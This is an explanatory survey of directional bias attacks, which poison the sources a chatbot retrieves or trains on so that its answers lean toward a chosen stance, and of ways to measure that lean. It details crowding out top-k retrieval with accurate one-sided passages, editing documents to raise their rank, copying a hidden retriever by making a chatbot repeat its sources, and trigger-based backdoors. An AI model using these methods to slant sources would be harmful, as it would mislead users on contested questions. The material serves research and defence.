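# Directional bias attacks on AI outputs: tilting answers toward a chosen interpretation, attribution or narrative through altered sources

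## What a directional bias attack is and how sources shape an AI's answer

In a directional bias attack, an attacker alters the texts that an AI system learns from or looks up so that its answers lean toward a chosen interpretation, attribution or narrative. The altered texts can be false, but they can also be accurate in every line. Accurate texts make the attack hard to defend against, because fact-checking finds no errors even though the answer misleads by what it leaves out.

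Suppose, for example, that a user asks two chatbots whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $17 an hour. One replies that the change would raise pay for up to 19 million workers and lift 400,000 people out of poverty, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. It adds that many studies have found little or no effect on employment. The other replies that the CBO expects lower employment and higher prices, interest rates and federal deficits, and that many studies have found substantial job losses.

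Both replies report real documents fairly. The benefits appear in *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023), from the office of Rep. Bobby Scott, who supported the bill. The costs appear in *CBO report*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against it. Both documents describe the same CBO analysis, *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023). CBO's guide, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, mentions both groups of studies and notes that findings vary widely.

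Each chatbot reply frames the evidence by selecting and emphasizing facts in a way that makes one reading of them seem natural. It also takes a stance on a contested question, which can be for, against or neutral. Tilt is the shift from an even-handed reply to a slanted one caused by an attacker's documents. Researchers measure it with a stance score averaged over many answers, or with a polarization score computed from the text itself.

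### Two routes from a source to an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Wording and associations that recur in the training text therefore become more likely in the output. An attacker could target any stage at which text enters training. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, lists these stages as pre-training on huge, only partly curated collections from the web, then fine-tuning on much smaller sets of examples, then adjustment to human ratings.

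A page written today affects a model's weights only after a developer collects it and trains on it. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so an edit present on the day of a snapshot stays in the training data even after editors correct the live page. Hershkovitz describes attacks on the training of deployed models as still largely theoretical, though he treats politically motivated editing of Wikipedia as established fact.

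Retrieval works faster and doesn't change the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up documents for each question and writes its answer from them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which presents an early attack on such systems, divides them into a database of texts, a retriever that selects some of those texts, and a language model that takes the selected texts as input.

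The retriever needs a way to tell which texts bear on a question, and embeddings provide it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, often several hundred of them, and the software that produces it places texts with similar content close together. A question about the minimum wage lands near passages on pay and jobs and far from passages on penguins. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a document *d* with embeddings *E(q)* and *E(d)*,

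$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The retriever ranks every document by this number, keeps the top *k* and discards the rest. In Wu and Saxena (2025), *Epistemic Bias Injection*, *k* is 5. Typical retrieved pages are long, and a larger *k* would slow the system down and hand the model more irrelevant text.

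Most of an attacker's leverage comes from that cut-off. Suppose a database holds twenty passages on the minimum wage, ten for and ten against, and the system passes the top five to the model. An attacker adds four passages against, each matching the likely question closely enough to outrank the original twenty. The poisoning share, the fraction of documents on the topic that the attacker supplied, is 4 in 24, or about 17%, but the attacker supplied 4 of the 5 passages the model receives.

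The ranking does not favor true or balanced sources, and the model does not reliably restore balance in its answer. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that the more faithfully a model using RAG follows its documents, the more likely it is to take on their lean. Developers want this faithfulness because it keeps a model from inventing things. Wu and Saxena compared the lean of retrieved passages with the lean of the resulting answers on 452 topics. The two were correlated in all three models they tested, even though the models were told to think critically about what they read.

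Chatbots that search the live web add some steps. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model writes its own search queries, a search engine returns ranked pages, and the model chooses among them, sometimes over several rounds. A website's age and reputation, as well as its text, affect which pages are used. A person looking at a page of search results can see when it consists of blogs and fringe forums, but that warning sign is lost when the chatbot turns the results into a fluent paragraph with a few citations.

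### What the attacker wants to move

An attack on interpretation changes what a reader concludes from the facts. Wu and Saxena give the example of a user who asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The ordinary answer cites an established safety record from extensive trials. The tilted answer mentions that experts generally consider the vaccine safe, then focuses on reports of persistent fatigue and possible long-term effects.

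Attribution is the statement of who did, said, made or owns something. After a gunman attacked people in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming Antifa and other left-wing groups appeared online before officials had released any information. Guerra and colleagues recount that searches for the town's name brought up those pages. These were ordinary search engines, but a chatbot searching the web in the same hours would have had access to the same pages.

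An attacker can spread a narrative across the answers to many questions. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI bubble in the stock market. The attacker does not need to target the obvious question, which a platform may be monitoring, and instead poisons documents on related subjects: Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but a user who asks several of these questions comes away with the attacker's narrative.

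### Four ways to alter the sources

The crudest method is to publish false documents, which may contain plain lies, invented expert quotations or reports of research that never took place. These documents can work well, but each contains a falsehood that a fact-checker could in principle catch.

One-sided poisoning removes that weakness. The attacker adds documents whose claims are true but which all favour the same side. On a contested issue both sides have genuine arguments, so, as Yang and colleagues observe, nobody needs to fabricate anything; supplying one side's arguments in bulk is enough. Wu and Saxena had a language model write such passages and then ran an automated fact-checker over them. Among the claims that the checker could judge, it supported 73% in passages leaning one way and 79% in passages leaning the other, against 63% in ordinary passages. The attack text looked more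 factual than the real thing. (The checker could reach no verdict on roughly 70% of sentences in either kind of text, so "true" here means true as far as the software could tell.)

An attacker can also edit existing documents. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) is the main research example. It swaps words, rewrites sentences and inserts phrases until a document favors the desired view, then adds text that raises the document's ranking. An edited document has an advantage over a new page because it keeps the name and standing of its host.

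Models favor sources with higher standing, but repetition can outweigh that preference. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail. The tables described invented people, buildings and companies, so the models could not rely on memory. The models generally sided with government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to that version, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Naming two users in the heading of a single table had very little effect, and the models still sided with the government.

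Repetition alone can therefore tilt an answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect with real web pages on 1,635 controversial questions. When every document opposed a model's initial answer, paraphrases of one document reversed that answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. In the cases that flipped, it took slightly more paraphrases (about two) than distinct documents (about one and a half). Larger models changed their answers less. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Schuster and colleagues forced a choice between two options in most of their tests, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer chatbots writing free text.

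Real campaigns mix these methods. The Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites, is the best-known case.

### Where the definition stops

Prompt injection is the most similar attack. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, for example an order to describe newer vendors as more reliable, and the model follows it as though the user had given it. A directional bias attack contains no instructions, only ordinary statements that the model summarizes as usual. Zou and colleagues cite detectors that catch injected instructions at a very high rate, but those detectors have no instructions to catch in a well-written, one-sided article. MITRE, an American non-profit, however, lists misleading content and hidden instructions together under *RAG Poisoning* in its catalogue of attacks on AI.

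Microsoft (2026) describes a related attack, AI memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants instructions or false information in the notes an assistant keeps about its user. The aim may be the same, but the attacker tampers with one person's assistant rather than the shared sources.

*PoisonedRAG* is the standard example of poisoning that aims at one wrong fact. The attacker picks a target question and a target answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". A malicious text must rank high enough for the retriever to select it, and it must then lead the model to the target answer. These two conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question ranks very well but doesn't answer it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. With five such texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, the system gave the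 attacker's answer 97% of the time on a standard set of questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

An attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al.) either succeeds or fails, and anyone with a reference book can spot the false answer, but a tilted answer on the minimum wage has no correct version to compare it with. The two kinds of attack do overlap. A false document can tilt an answer, and *PoisonedRAG* lists slanted product recommendations among the possible uses of its method.

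The hardest boundary to police is the one with bias that nobody intended. Scott's press release is true and one-sided, which is exactly what an attacker would want to publish. Yet his office wrote it to persuade people, and a chatbot that happened to retrieve it and four others like it would lean without any attack. What separates the cases is purpose: a poisoned source is a document that someone wrote or changed in order to influence an AI system. (Fairness attacks are deliberate too, but they aim to make a system treat social groups unequally.)

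Wu and Saxena define the bias as the shift between the answer with the injected passages and the answer without them, so they don't have to say what a neutral answer would be. Under this definition, an attacker who moves a lopsided answer toward the middle has still carried out an attack, which is slightly odd. A more serious difficulty is that the definition requires the answer without the injected passages. Experimenters have that answer because they hold a clean copy of the database, but an investigator looking at a live chatbot usually doesn't have it.

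### What the attacker can and cannot touch

Most of this research assumes a fairly weak attacker who can publish or edit sources but cannot change the model. In Wu and Saxena's version, the attacker can only add a limited number of new passages where the system will collect them, and cannot change the model, the retriever or the existing documents. They describe *Topic-FlipRAG* as more demanding because its attacker must be able to change documents already in the database. That would take an insider at a private company archive, but only an internet connection for Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

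Guerra and colleagues tested whether a single web page could shape an AI's answers. They created 56 data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their content appeared in 31% of all test conditions, and in 42% of those where the page was on a website that search engines had indexed. A single page would not have the same effect on a topic like the minimum wage, where it would compete with thousands of others.

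### Names for the same thing

The field has no settled name. Duane Forrester, a marketing writer who once worked at Microsoft, proposed "directed bias attack" in *A Hidden Risk in AI Discovery*, calling it "my phrase". In his scenario, which he described as hypothetical, a rival floods the web with the same complaint about a company until a chatbot mistakes the volume of complaints for consensus. "Directional bias attack" is a similar term with a wider scope.

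Researchers mostly call these attacks "opinion manipulation". *FlippedRAG* (2025) used the term for attacks on controversial questions, *Topic-FlipRAG* for attacks on sets of questions about one topic, and Gong and colleagues for attacks on a network of related topics. Wu and Saxena prefer "epistemic bias injection" and Yang and colleagues prefer "stance poisoning", but both use their terms only for attacks with factually correct documents. In an older, related attack, the attacker interferes with training to produce a "spinned" model, which takes a chosen point of view only when a particular trigger word appears in the text. Schneier drew security readers' attention to this attack in *Adversarial ML Attack*.

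## Measuring which way an answer leans

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference answer, so it can't be measured for contested questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The attack success rate, the usual measure in poisoning research, doesn't work for these questions either, because it is how often a system gives a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance.

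Developers of RAG systems also measure faithfulness, which is how well an answer's claims match the retrieved documents. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating these systems, measures both faithfulness and the answer's relevance to the question. Yang and colleagues point out that an answer can do well on these measures while giving only one side. Suppose a system retrieves five accurate passages against a higher minimum wage and summarizes them well. Every claim has a source and the answer addresses the question, but it leaves out the case for a higher wage. An answer that added that case from the model's memory could even score lower on faithfulness, because no retrieved document would support the addition.

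### The stance score

Yang and colleagues therefore measure the lean directly. A separate language model, the judge, reads each answer and labels it for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). The stance score is the average label:

$$s=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'}v(a_q)$$

Here *Q′* is the set of questions that received a usable answer, *a_q* is the answer to question *q*, and *v* is that answer's label. The score runs from −1 (every answer is against) to +1 (every answer is for).

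Suppose a chatbot answers ten policy questions, and the judge labels six answers "for", two "neutral" and two "against". The stance score is (6 − 2)/10 = +0.4. Four "for" and six "neutral" answers would also give +0.4, although that chatbot takes no side on most questions and never argues against anything. The score describes a whole set of answers, and a single answer that takes a side does not indicate a problem.

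Now suppose the same chatbot gets a strict content filter and refuses half the questions, leaving three answers for, one neutral and one against. The remaining answers still score 2/5 = +0.4. Counting each refusal as 0 would lower the score to 2/10 = +0.2 and make it look as if the filter had halved the lean. Yang and colleagues avoid this by leaving out refusals, answers that a content filter blocked, and judge outputs that their software couldn't read, and they report those counts separately. For most models they dropped at most 5 of 210 answers in any test, but for Google's Gemma-4-31B they dropped 18 in one test.

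Leaving refusals out can hide a lean if the chatbot mostly refuses when it would otherwise have argued against the position. Yang and colleagues recalculated their main comparisons with every refusal counted as for, then as neutral, then as against. The direction of the results stayed the same each time.

Answers on the same topic also tend to lean the same way, so ten answers that share topics carry less information than ten on separate topics. Suppose five of the ten original answers concern the minimum wage and all favor it, scoring +1, while the other five concern nuclear power and average −0.2. The overall lean of +0.4 then comes entirely from the minimum wage. To see how much a score depends on the choice of topics, Yang and colleagues draw whole topics at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from their questions. With only two topics, the result is +1, +0.4 or −0.2 depending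 on the draw, a range too wide to show which way the answers lean.

Their actual test had 42 topics with five questions each, and they repeated the draw 5,000 times. The recalculated scores gave a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 on either side of the score. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the answers are balanced, because it also includes small leans.

### How far to trust the judge

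Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge and never had it grade answers from its own model family. Its labels matched reference labels that one of the researchers had reviewed on 45 of 50 answers. The kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85.

The agreement is good, but the check was limited. The reviewer checked labels that a model had already filled in, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful one. All 50 answers also came from a system that nobody had attacked, so the check doesn't cover the tilted answers the judge was meant to catch. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

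Models that classify text by stance can also confuse tone with position. In the same study, a smaller model used to classify documents labeled two passages as opposing electronic voting machines when both supported them. The passages argued for the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier treated the harsh language as opposition to the machines. *Topic-FlipRAG* uses separate models to classify stance and sentiment.

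### Average stance variation

*Topic-FlipRAG* also measures average stance variation. It scores each answer 0 for against, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting, then averages the absolute differences between the scores with and without the attack.

Average stance variation is based on absolute differences, so it doesn't show direction. If one answer moves from against to neutral and another moves from for to neutral, the variation is 1, although the average stance score is unchanged. The measure also includes random variation, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. With no attack, it was about 0.24. *Topic-FlipRAG* therefore also reports a figure with this background variation subtracted, which removes about half of its typical raw result of 0.49.

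### The polarization score

A label of +1 covers everything from mild approval to a call to arms. Wu and Saxena wanted a continuous scale that needed no labeled examples, so they calculated one in four steps from the embeddings that retrieval systems already use.

1. Collect a small set of anchor passages that take different sides on one question.
2. Compute an embedding for each passage, which makes it a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.
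3. Find the direction in which the points spread out most. Statisticians call it the first principal component, and Wu and Saxena call it the polarization axis. If the rows of the matrix *E* are the anchors' embeddings, the axis is

$$u_{\text{polar}}=\underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \text{Var}(E\,u)$$

4. Take any new text *d*, compute its embedding *E(d)*, and project it onto the axis. The resulting number is the polarization score:

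$$PS(d)=u_{\text{polar}}\cdot E(d)$$

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with two supporting anchors at (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.1) and two opposing anchors at (−0.6, 0.1) and (−0.6, −0.1). The anchors differ far more in the first number than in the second, so the axis is (1, 0). A new passage at (0.3, 0.4) has a polarization score of 0.3, which is on the supporting side and half the supporting anchors' score of 0.6. The passage's second number, which might reflect writing style, doesn't affect the score.

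Wu and Saxena reason that the anchors share a topic and differ in stance, so stance should be the largest difference between them. This depends on choosing the anchors well. If every passage for a higher minimum wage discussed restaurant workers and every passage against it discussed the federal budget, the axis would partly measure subject matter. An answer about the budget would then appear to oppose a higher minimum wage, whatever its conclusion.

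The score's sign is arbitrary, so someone has to read a few passages to learn which end of the axis means "for". Supporting and opposing passages tend to fall on opposite sides of the average score, which need not be zero. Wu and Saxena therefore rely on differences between scores. They also show that two texts' scores can never differ by more than the distance between their embeddings, so two nearly identical texts can't receive very different scores.

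To test whether the score tracks stance, the researchers took 350 passages on 50 questions and had GPT-5.2 rate each on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the polarization scores was 0.91. A rank correlation of 1 means that both methods put the passages in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

This shows that two automatic methods agree, but not that people would see the same stances. The ratings came from a language model, which may make the same errors as the model that computed the embeddings. Both could treat a passage as moderate when most readers would find it slanted. Wu and Saxena note that *Topic-FlipRAG* validated this kind of rating against human annotation, but that study used a different judge and different texts.

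In this attack, the same polarization score selects the attacker's passages and measures how far the answers moved. If an axis captured something other than stance, the attack could push answers along that axis and appear to succeed without changing their stance.

### Distance from zero or shift from the unattacked answer

Yang and colleagues mainly measure a score's distance from zero, where answers for and against cancel out, while Wu and Saxena measure how far the score shifts from that of the unattacked answer.

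The choice of standard hardly matters on evenly contested questions. The system Yang and colleagues tested had a stance score of +0.043 before any attack, so an attack that moved it to +0.4 would look much the same by either standard. The two standards give different results when the evidence favors one side.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot in ten different ways whether children should get the measles vaccine. Without an attack, eight answers are for and two are neutral, giving a stance score of +0.8. An attacker then floods the chatbot's sources with accurate but one-sided passages about side effects. Now three answers are for, four are neutral and three are against, so the stance score falls to 0.

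| Invented case | Unattacked score | Attacked score | Distance from zero | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly contested policy | 0.0 | +0.4 | grows by 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Measles vaccine | +0.8 | 0.0 | shrinks by 0.8 | −0.8 |

The attack on the vaccine answers shifted their score twice as far as the attack on the policy answers did. If bias is measured by distance from zero, however, the vaccine attack appears to have removed the chatbot's bias. A developer who tuned a defence to bring every score close to zero would train the system to treat settled questions as open.

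Yang and colleagues guard against this by using only questions that have no widely accepted answer and have evidence for more than one position. Someone still has to decide which questions qualify, and an attacker has reason to influence that decision, since much propaganda tries to make settled matters look contested.

The shift has its own weakness because it takes the unattacked answer as the starting point, even if earlier propaganda has already slanted that answer. But a biased judge affects the shift less than it affects the distance from zero. If the judge scores every answer as slightly more favorable than it is, most of that error cancels when researchers subtract one score from another. Yang and colleagues list the judge's scoring scale among the possible causes of a small lean toward "for" that remained in some of their tests.

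With either reference point, scores on different topics can cancel out when averaged. A chatbot that argued for every gun control measure and against every nuclear plant could have an average score of zero.

### Paired-prompt tests

AI companies have to measure slant even when nobody is attacking them. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Asking readers is a direct way to measure perceived slant, but readers can judge only the text in front of them, and someone who has never encountered an argument is unlikely to notice that it's missing.

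In a paired-prompt test, the tester gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one for a persuasive essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. The tester then compares how the model treats each side, so nobody has to define a neutral answer.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics. A grading model checks whether the two replies to each pair have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either one is a refusal. Refusals count against a model because helping only one side is also a form of bias. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

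Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a new run of the test. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mainly from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. Scores this high leave little room for the test to distinguish between models.

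In Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, including of its own answers, so Anthropic regraded a sample with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85%. Models are evidently more consistent than people, but consistent graders can still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4.

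OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) extends the pairs to sets of five. It covers about 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
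- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias.

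OpenAI left web search out of the test because it involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. But newly published pages reach answers through web search, so a good score is weak evidence that answers resist poisoned sources. A tester could run the same questions with search switched on, before and after a suspected campaign, and compare the scores.

### Framing that a stance label misses

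Two answers can have the same stance label but leave different impressions. For example, a judge could reasonably label two answers neutral even if one begins with the 19 million workers who could get a raise and ends with a clause about possible job losses, while the other begins with the job losses and mentions the raises at the end.

Order is the easiest of these differences to record, by noting which side comes first and which comes last. For emphasis, a tester can count the words or distinct arguments each side gets. Hedging takes more care to assess, because a cautious writer hedges everything. Uneven hedging suggests a lean, as when a policy "may" bring benefits but "will" bring costs.

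Simple counts can easily mislead. Anthropic points out that comparing only the length of two replies would miss more persuasive wording in one of them. A rule that both replies must contain a word like "although" in their first ten words would fail almost every model, since wording varies even between balanced replies. Anthropic's own measure of opposing perspectives counts such qualifications as well as direct statements of the other side's case. Adding caveats evidently isn't the same as treating both sides equally well, since Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, yet the two models were 28 points apart on even-handedness.

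OpenAI's category of asymmetric coverage comes closest to measuring emphasis and omission. The grader checks whether an answer stresses one legitimate perspective or leaves others out when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided explanation. This was among the three most common forms of bias OpenAI found, along with stating personal opinions and amplifying the user's slant.

Yang and colleagues tried a graded measure, in which GPT-5.4 and two people rated how fully answers covered the relevant arguments on a five-point scale. The answers came from two versions of a system, tested on about 50 questions. All three raters gave the same version the higher average, but the gap was 0.35 and 0.43 points in the two people's ratings and 0.74 in GPT-5.4's. The two people agreed on which answer was better overall only 60% of the time. A model's ratings may therefore show which system covers more of the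 relevant arguments, but not reliably how much more.

Wu and Saxena doubt that framing needs its own measure. They argue that most debates reduce to for and against, and that changing how a text argues without changing which side it takes is unlikely to shift readers' beliefs systematically. They did not test this on readers, and their own HPV vaccine example fits the argument poorly, because the tilted answer raises doubt mainly through emphasis.

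## Tilting answers through documents the system looks up

A retrieval system passes only a few documents to the model, so each one an attacker adds to that list displaces another. Suppose a system retrieves two passages for raising the minimum wage, two against and one neutral. If each passage for scores +1, each against −1 and the neutral one 0, the average is 0. An attacker then publishes three passages for raising it, and all three outrank the originals. One original passage from each side fills the other two of the five places. The model now receives four passages for and one against, an average of +0.6.

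The attacker didn't delete anything. All eight passages are still in the database, where they average only +0.375, and the cut-off accounts for the rest of the lean. If the attacker supplies *m* of the *k* retrieved passages, all of them "for", and the other passages average *b*, the average of the whole list is

$$\frac{m+(k-m)\,b}{k}$$

When the other passages balance out (*b* = 0), this equals *m*/*k*. Three attacking passages give +0.6 in a list of five and +0.15 in a list of twenty.

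Models change their answers much less when they receive documents from both sides, so an attacker gains by keeping the other side's documents off the list. Naphade gave four models the full set of web documents on each question, about nine on average, split almost evenly between yes and no. The models dropped their initial answers on only 10% to 22% of questions. When every document opposed the initial answer, they dropped it more than 60% of the time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a mixed set will often support the answer the model had already given, but the attacker's gain is still clearly large.

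### Choosing true facts that favor one side

BadRAG, a 2024 attack, is the forerunner of this kind of poisoning. It is mainly a backdoor, meaning the retriever ranks the attacker's passages highly only when a question contains a chosen trigger. In one version, called "selective fact as an attack", those passages contain real facts picked to slant the answer. Yang and colleagues consider it the most similar attack to their own, but note that the BadRAG work did not separately measure how such passages change the balance of stances among the retrieved documents.

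*FlippedRAG* classifies BadRAG as a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs to know the internal workings of the retriever. Someone outside the company that runs a chatbot would rarely have that knowledge. *FlippedRAG* also describes BadRAG's effect as a change of sentiment rather than of opinion.

Wu and Saxena designed epistemic bias injection for an attacker who has no inside knowledge and uses no trigger. Each injected passage must match the question more closely than ordinary passages do, or the retriever will leave it out. The injected passages must all lean the same way relative to the ordinary ones, or they will cancel each other out. They must also have no visible flaw, such as a false statement, a clumsy sentence or an instruction to the model.

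The attacker has a language model write several passages on the question from different viewpoints and computes a polarization score for each. The passage with the most extreme score becomes the pattern for the rest. The model then writes more passages on the same side, with different evidence and wording, and the attacker discards any whose score is too far from the pattern's. Finally, the attacker posts the remaining passages on wikis, blogs or public datasets where a RAG system might collect them. The varied wording makes the passages look natural and gets them past filters that remove near-duplicates.

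Hardly any of this work requires knowledge of the subject. Software can do all of it except checking which side the chosen passage takes.

Wu and Saxena tested the attack on 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, about ten pages per question. They added one, five or ten passages for each question, so roughly 9%, 33% or 49% of the collection was poisoned. The attacker didn't know which embedding software the system used and scored the passages with a different one. Even so, 86% to 88% of the passages were both more relevant than the ordinary ones and consistently slanted. In the worst case, they crowded out 98% of the relevant ordinary passages that the retriever had found before the attack.

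The models' answers leaned the same way as the passages. Wu and Saxena gave identical passages to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), a DeepSeek model with 14 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the answers of all three shifted by similar amounts. Before the attack, the answers leaned about as much as the passages did, so the models added little lean of their own. Wu and Saxena conclude that using a larger model or a different design doesn't by itself protect against the attack. But three models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence for a claim about size, and Naphade's results, discussed below, suggest the opposite.

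Fact-checking software found support for more of the checkable sentences in these passages than in ordinary Wikipedia passages, but the ordinary passages weren't necessarily less accurate. The software checked each sentence separately, so a claim that was true in its context could fail without that context. Language models asked to be factual probably write more self-contained sentences, which would be more likely to pass.

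### How the tilt grows with the poisoning share

Yang and colleagues used a language model to rework arguments from ProCon.org, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, into 588 passages, half for and half against. Two annotators checked 252 of them and, after settling their disagreements, judged that every passage was clearly one-sided and that its sources supported every checkable claim. Those sources were also ProCon passages, so the annotators confirmed that the rewriting had added no falsehoods, but not that every original argument was sound.

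The researchers put these passages into a collection of about 52,000 documents and asked 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. The collection already held an average of about 35 human-written arguments per topic. In each run, they added two, four, five or seven passages per topic, all on the same side. Seven per topic made up about 0.6% of the collection. The system retrieved five documents for each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers.

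| Passages added per topic | Average poisoning share | Stance score, "for" passages added | Stance score, "against" passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The scores moved in the attacker's direction every time, and moved further as the share grew. Yang and colleagues also tested this model without poisoning, and it scored +0.043. Relative to that baseline, the attack at the highest share shifted the score by +0.330 or −0.368, depending on the attacker's chosen direction.

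At the lowest share, two "for" passages per topic, the score was +0.115, with a 95% interval from +0.014 to +0.215. Yang and colleagues emphasize that all eight scores in the table, including this one, differ clearly from zero. But the interval also contains +0.043, the score with no attack, so the two passages may have had very little effect. That baseline score is itself weak evidence, because the researchers reused answers from an earlier run and had no record of the exact model version.

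At the highest poisoning share, 19%, the attacker supplied on average 1.7 of the five retrieved documents (35%) in the "for" run and 1.4 (28%) in the "against" run, so the attack did not need a majority of the retrieved documents.

The formula for crowding out predicts these results surprisingly well. If the other retrieved documents balanced out, it would give average leans of +0.35 and −0.28 for the documents the model received, and the answers scored +0.37 and −0.33. The close match is probably partly coincidence, because Yang and colleagues don't report the average lean of the other documents, and an answer labeled "for" can still contain much of the opposing case. But the figures are consistent with a model whose answers lean roughly as much as the documents it receives.

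Yang and colleagues then repeated the test at the 18.9% share with four models from other companies. They ran no clean baseline for these models, so the shift from an unattacked answer is unknown. Subtracting the "against" score from the "for" score gives a measure of the attack's effect that doesn't need a baseline, because any lean a model has in both runs cancels out.

| Model | "For" passages added | "Against" passages added | Difference |
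|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |

Four of the five models moved by similar amounts. Google's Gemma moved about half as far, mainly because the "against" passages had little effect on it. It may be less affected by arguments against a proposal, or it may lean toward "for" to begin with. A clean run would have shown which.

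The test may overstate the attack's effect in one way and understate it in another. The models had instructions to answer only from the retrieved documents, not to refuse, and not to complain that the documents were insufficient. They therefore couldn't add the missing side from their own knowledge or warn the user that the sources looked one-sided, whereas many real chatbots can do both. On the other hand, this attacker made no special effort to raise the passages' ranking, which is the focus of the next two attacks.

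### Editing documents and raising their rank

Many topics already have documents that support the attacker's position but rank too low for the system to use. *FlippedRAG* raises their ranking by adding a short piece of text to the beginning of such a document, which makes the retriever score it as a closer match to the question. The system then uses the document, and the document's own argument tilts the answer.

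The attacker can't see the retriever, so they don't know what text it would rank highly. *FlippedRAG* solves this by building a copy. The attacker asks the target system many questions and instructs it to repeat the documents it looked up. ChatGPT did this word for word when the researchers tried it with web search in March 2025. The replies show which documents the hidden retriever ranked highly for each question, and the attacker trains their own retriever on these examples. For a typical question, about 60% of the copy's top ten documents matched the original's. The attacker then searches for text that reads naturally and raises a document's rank in the copy, and relies on it to work in the original too.

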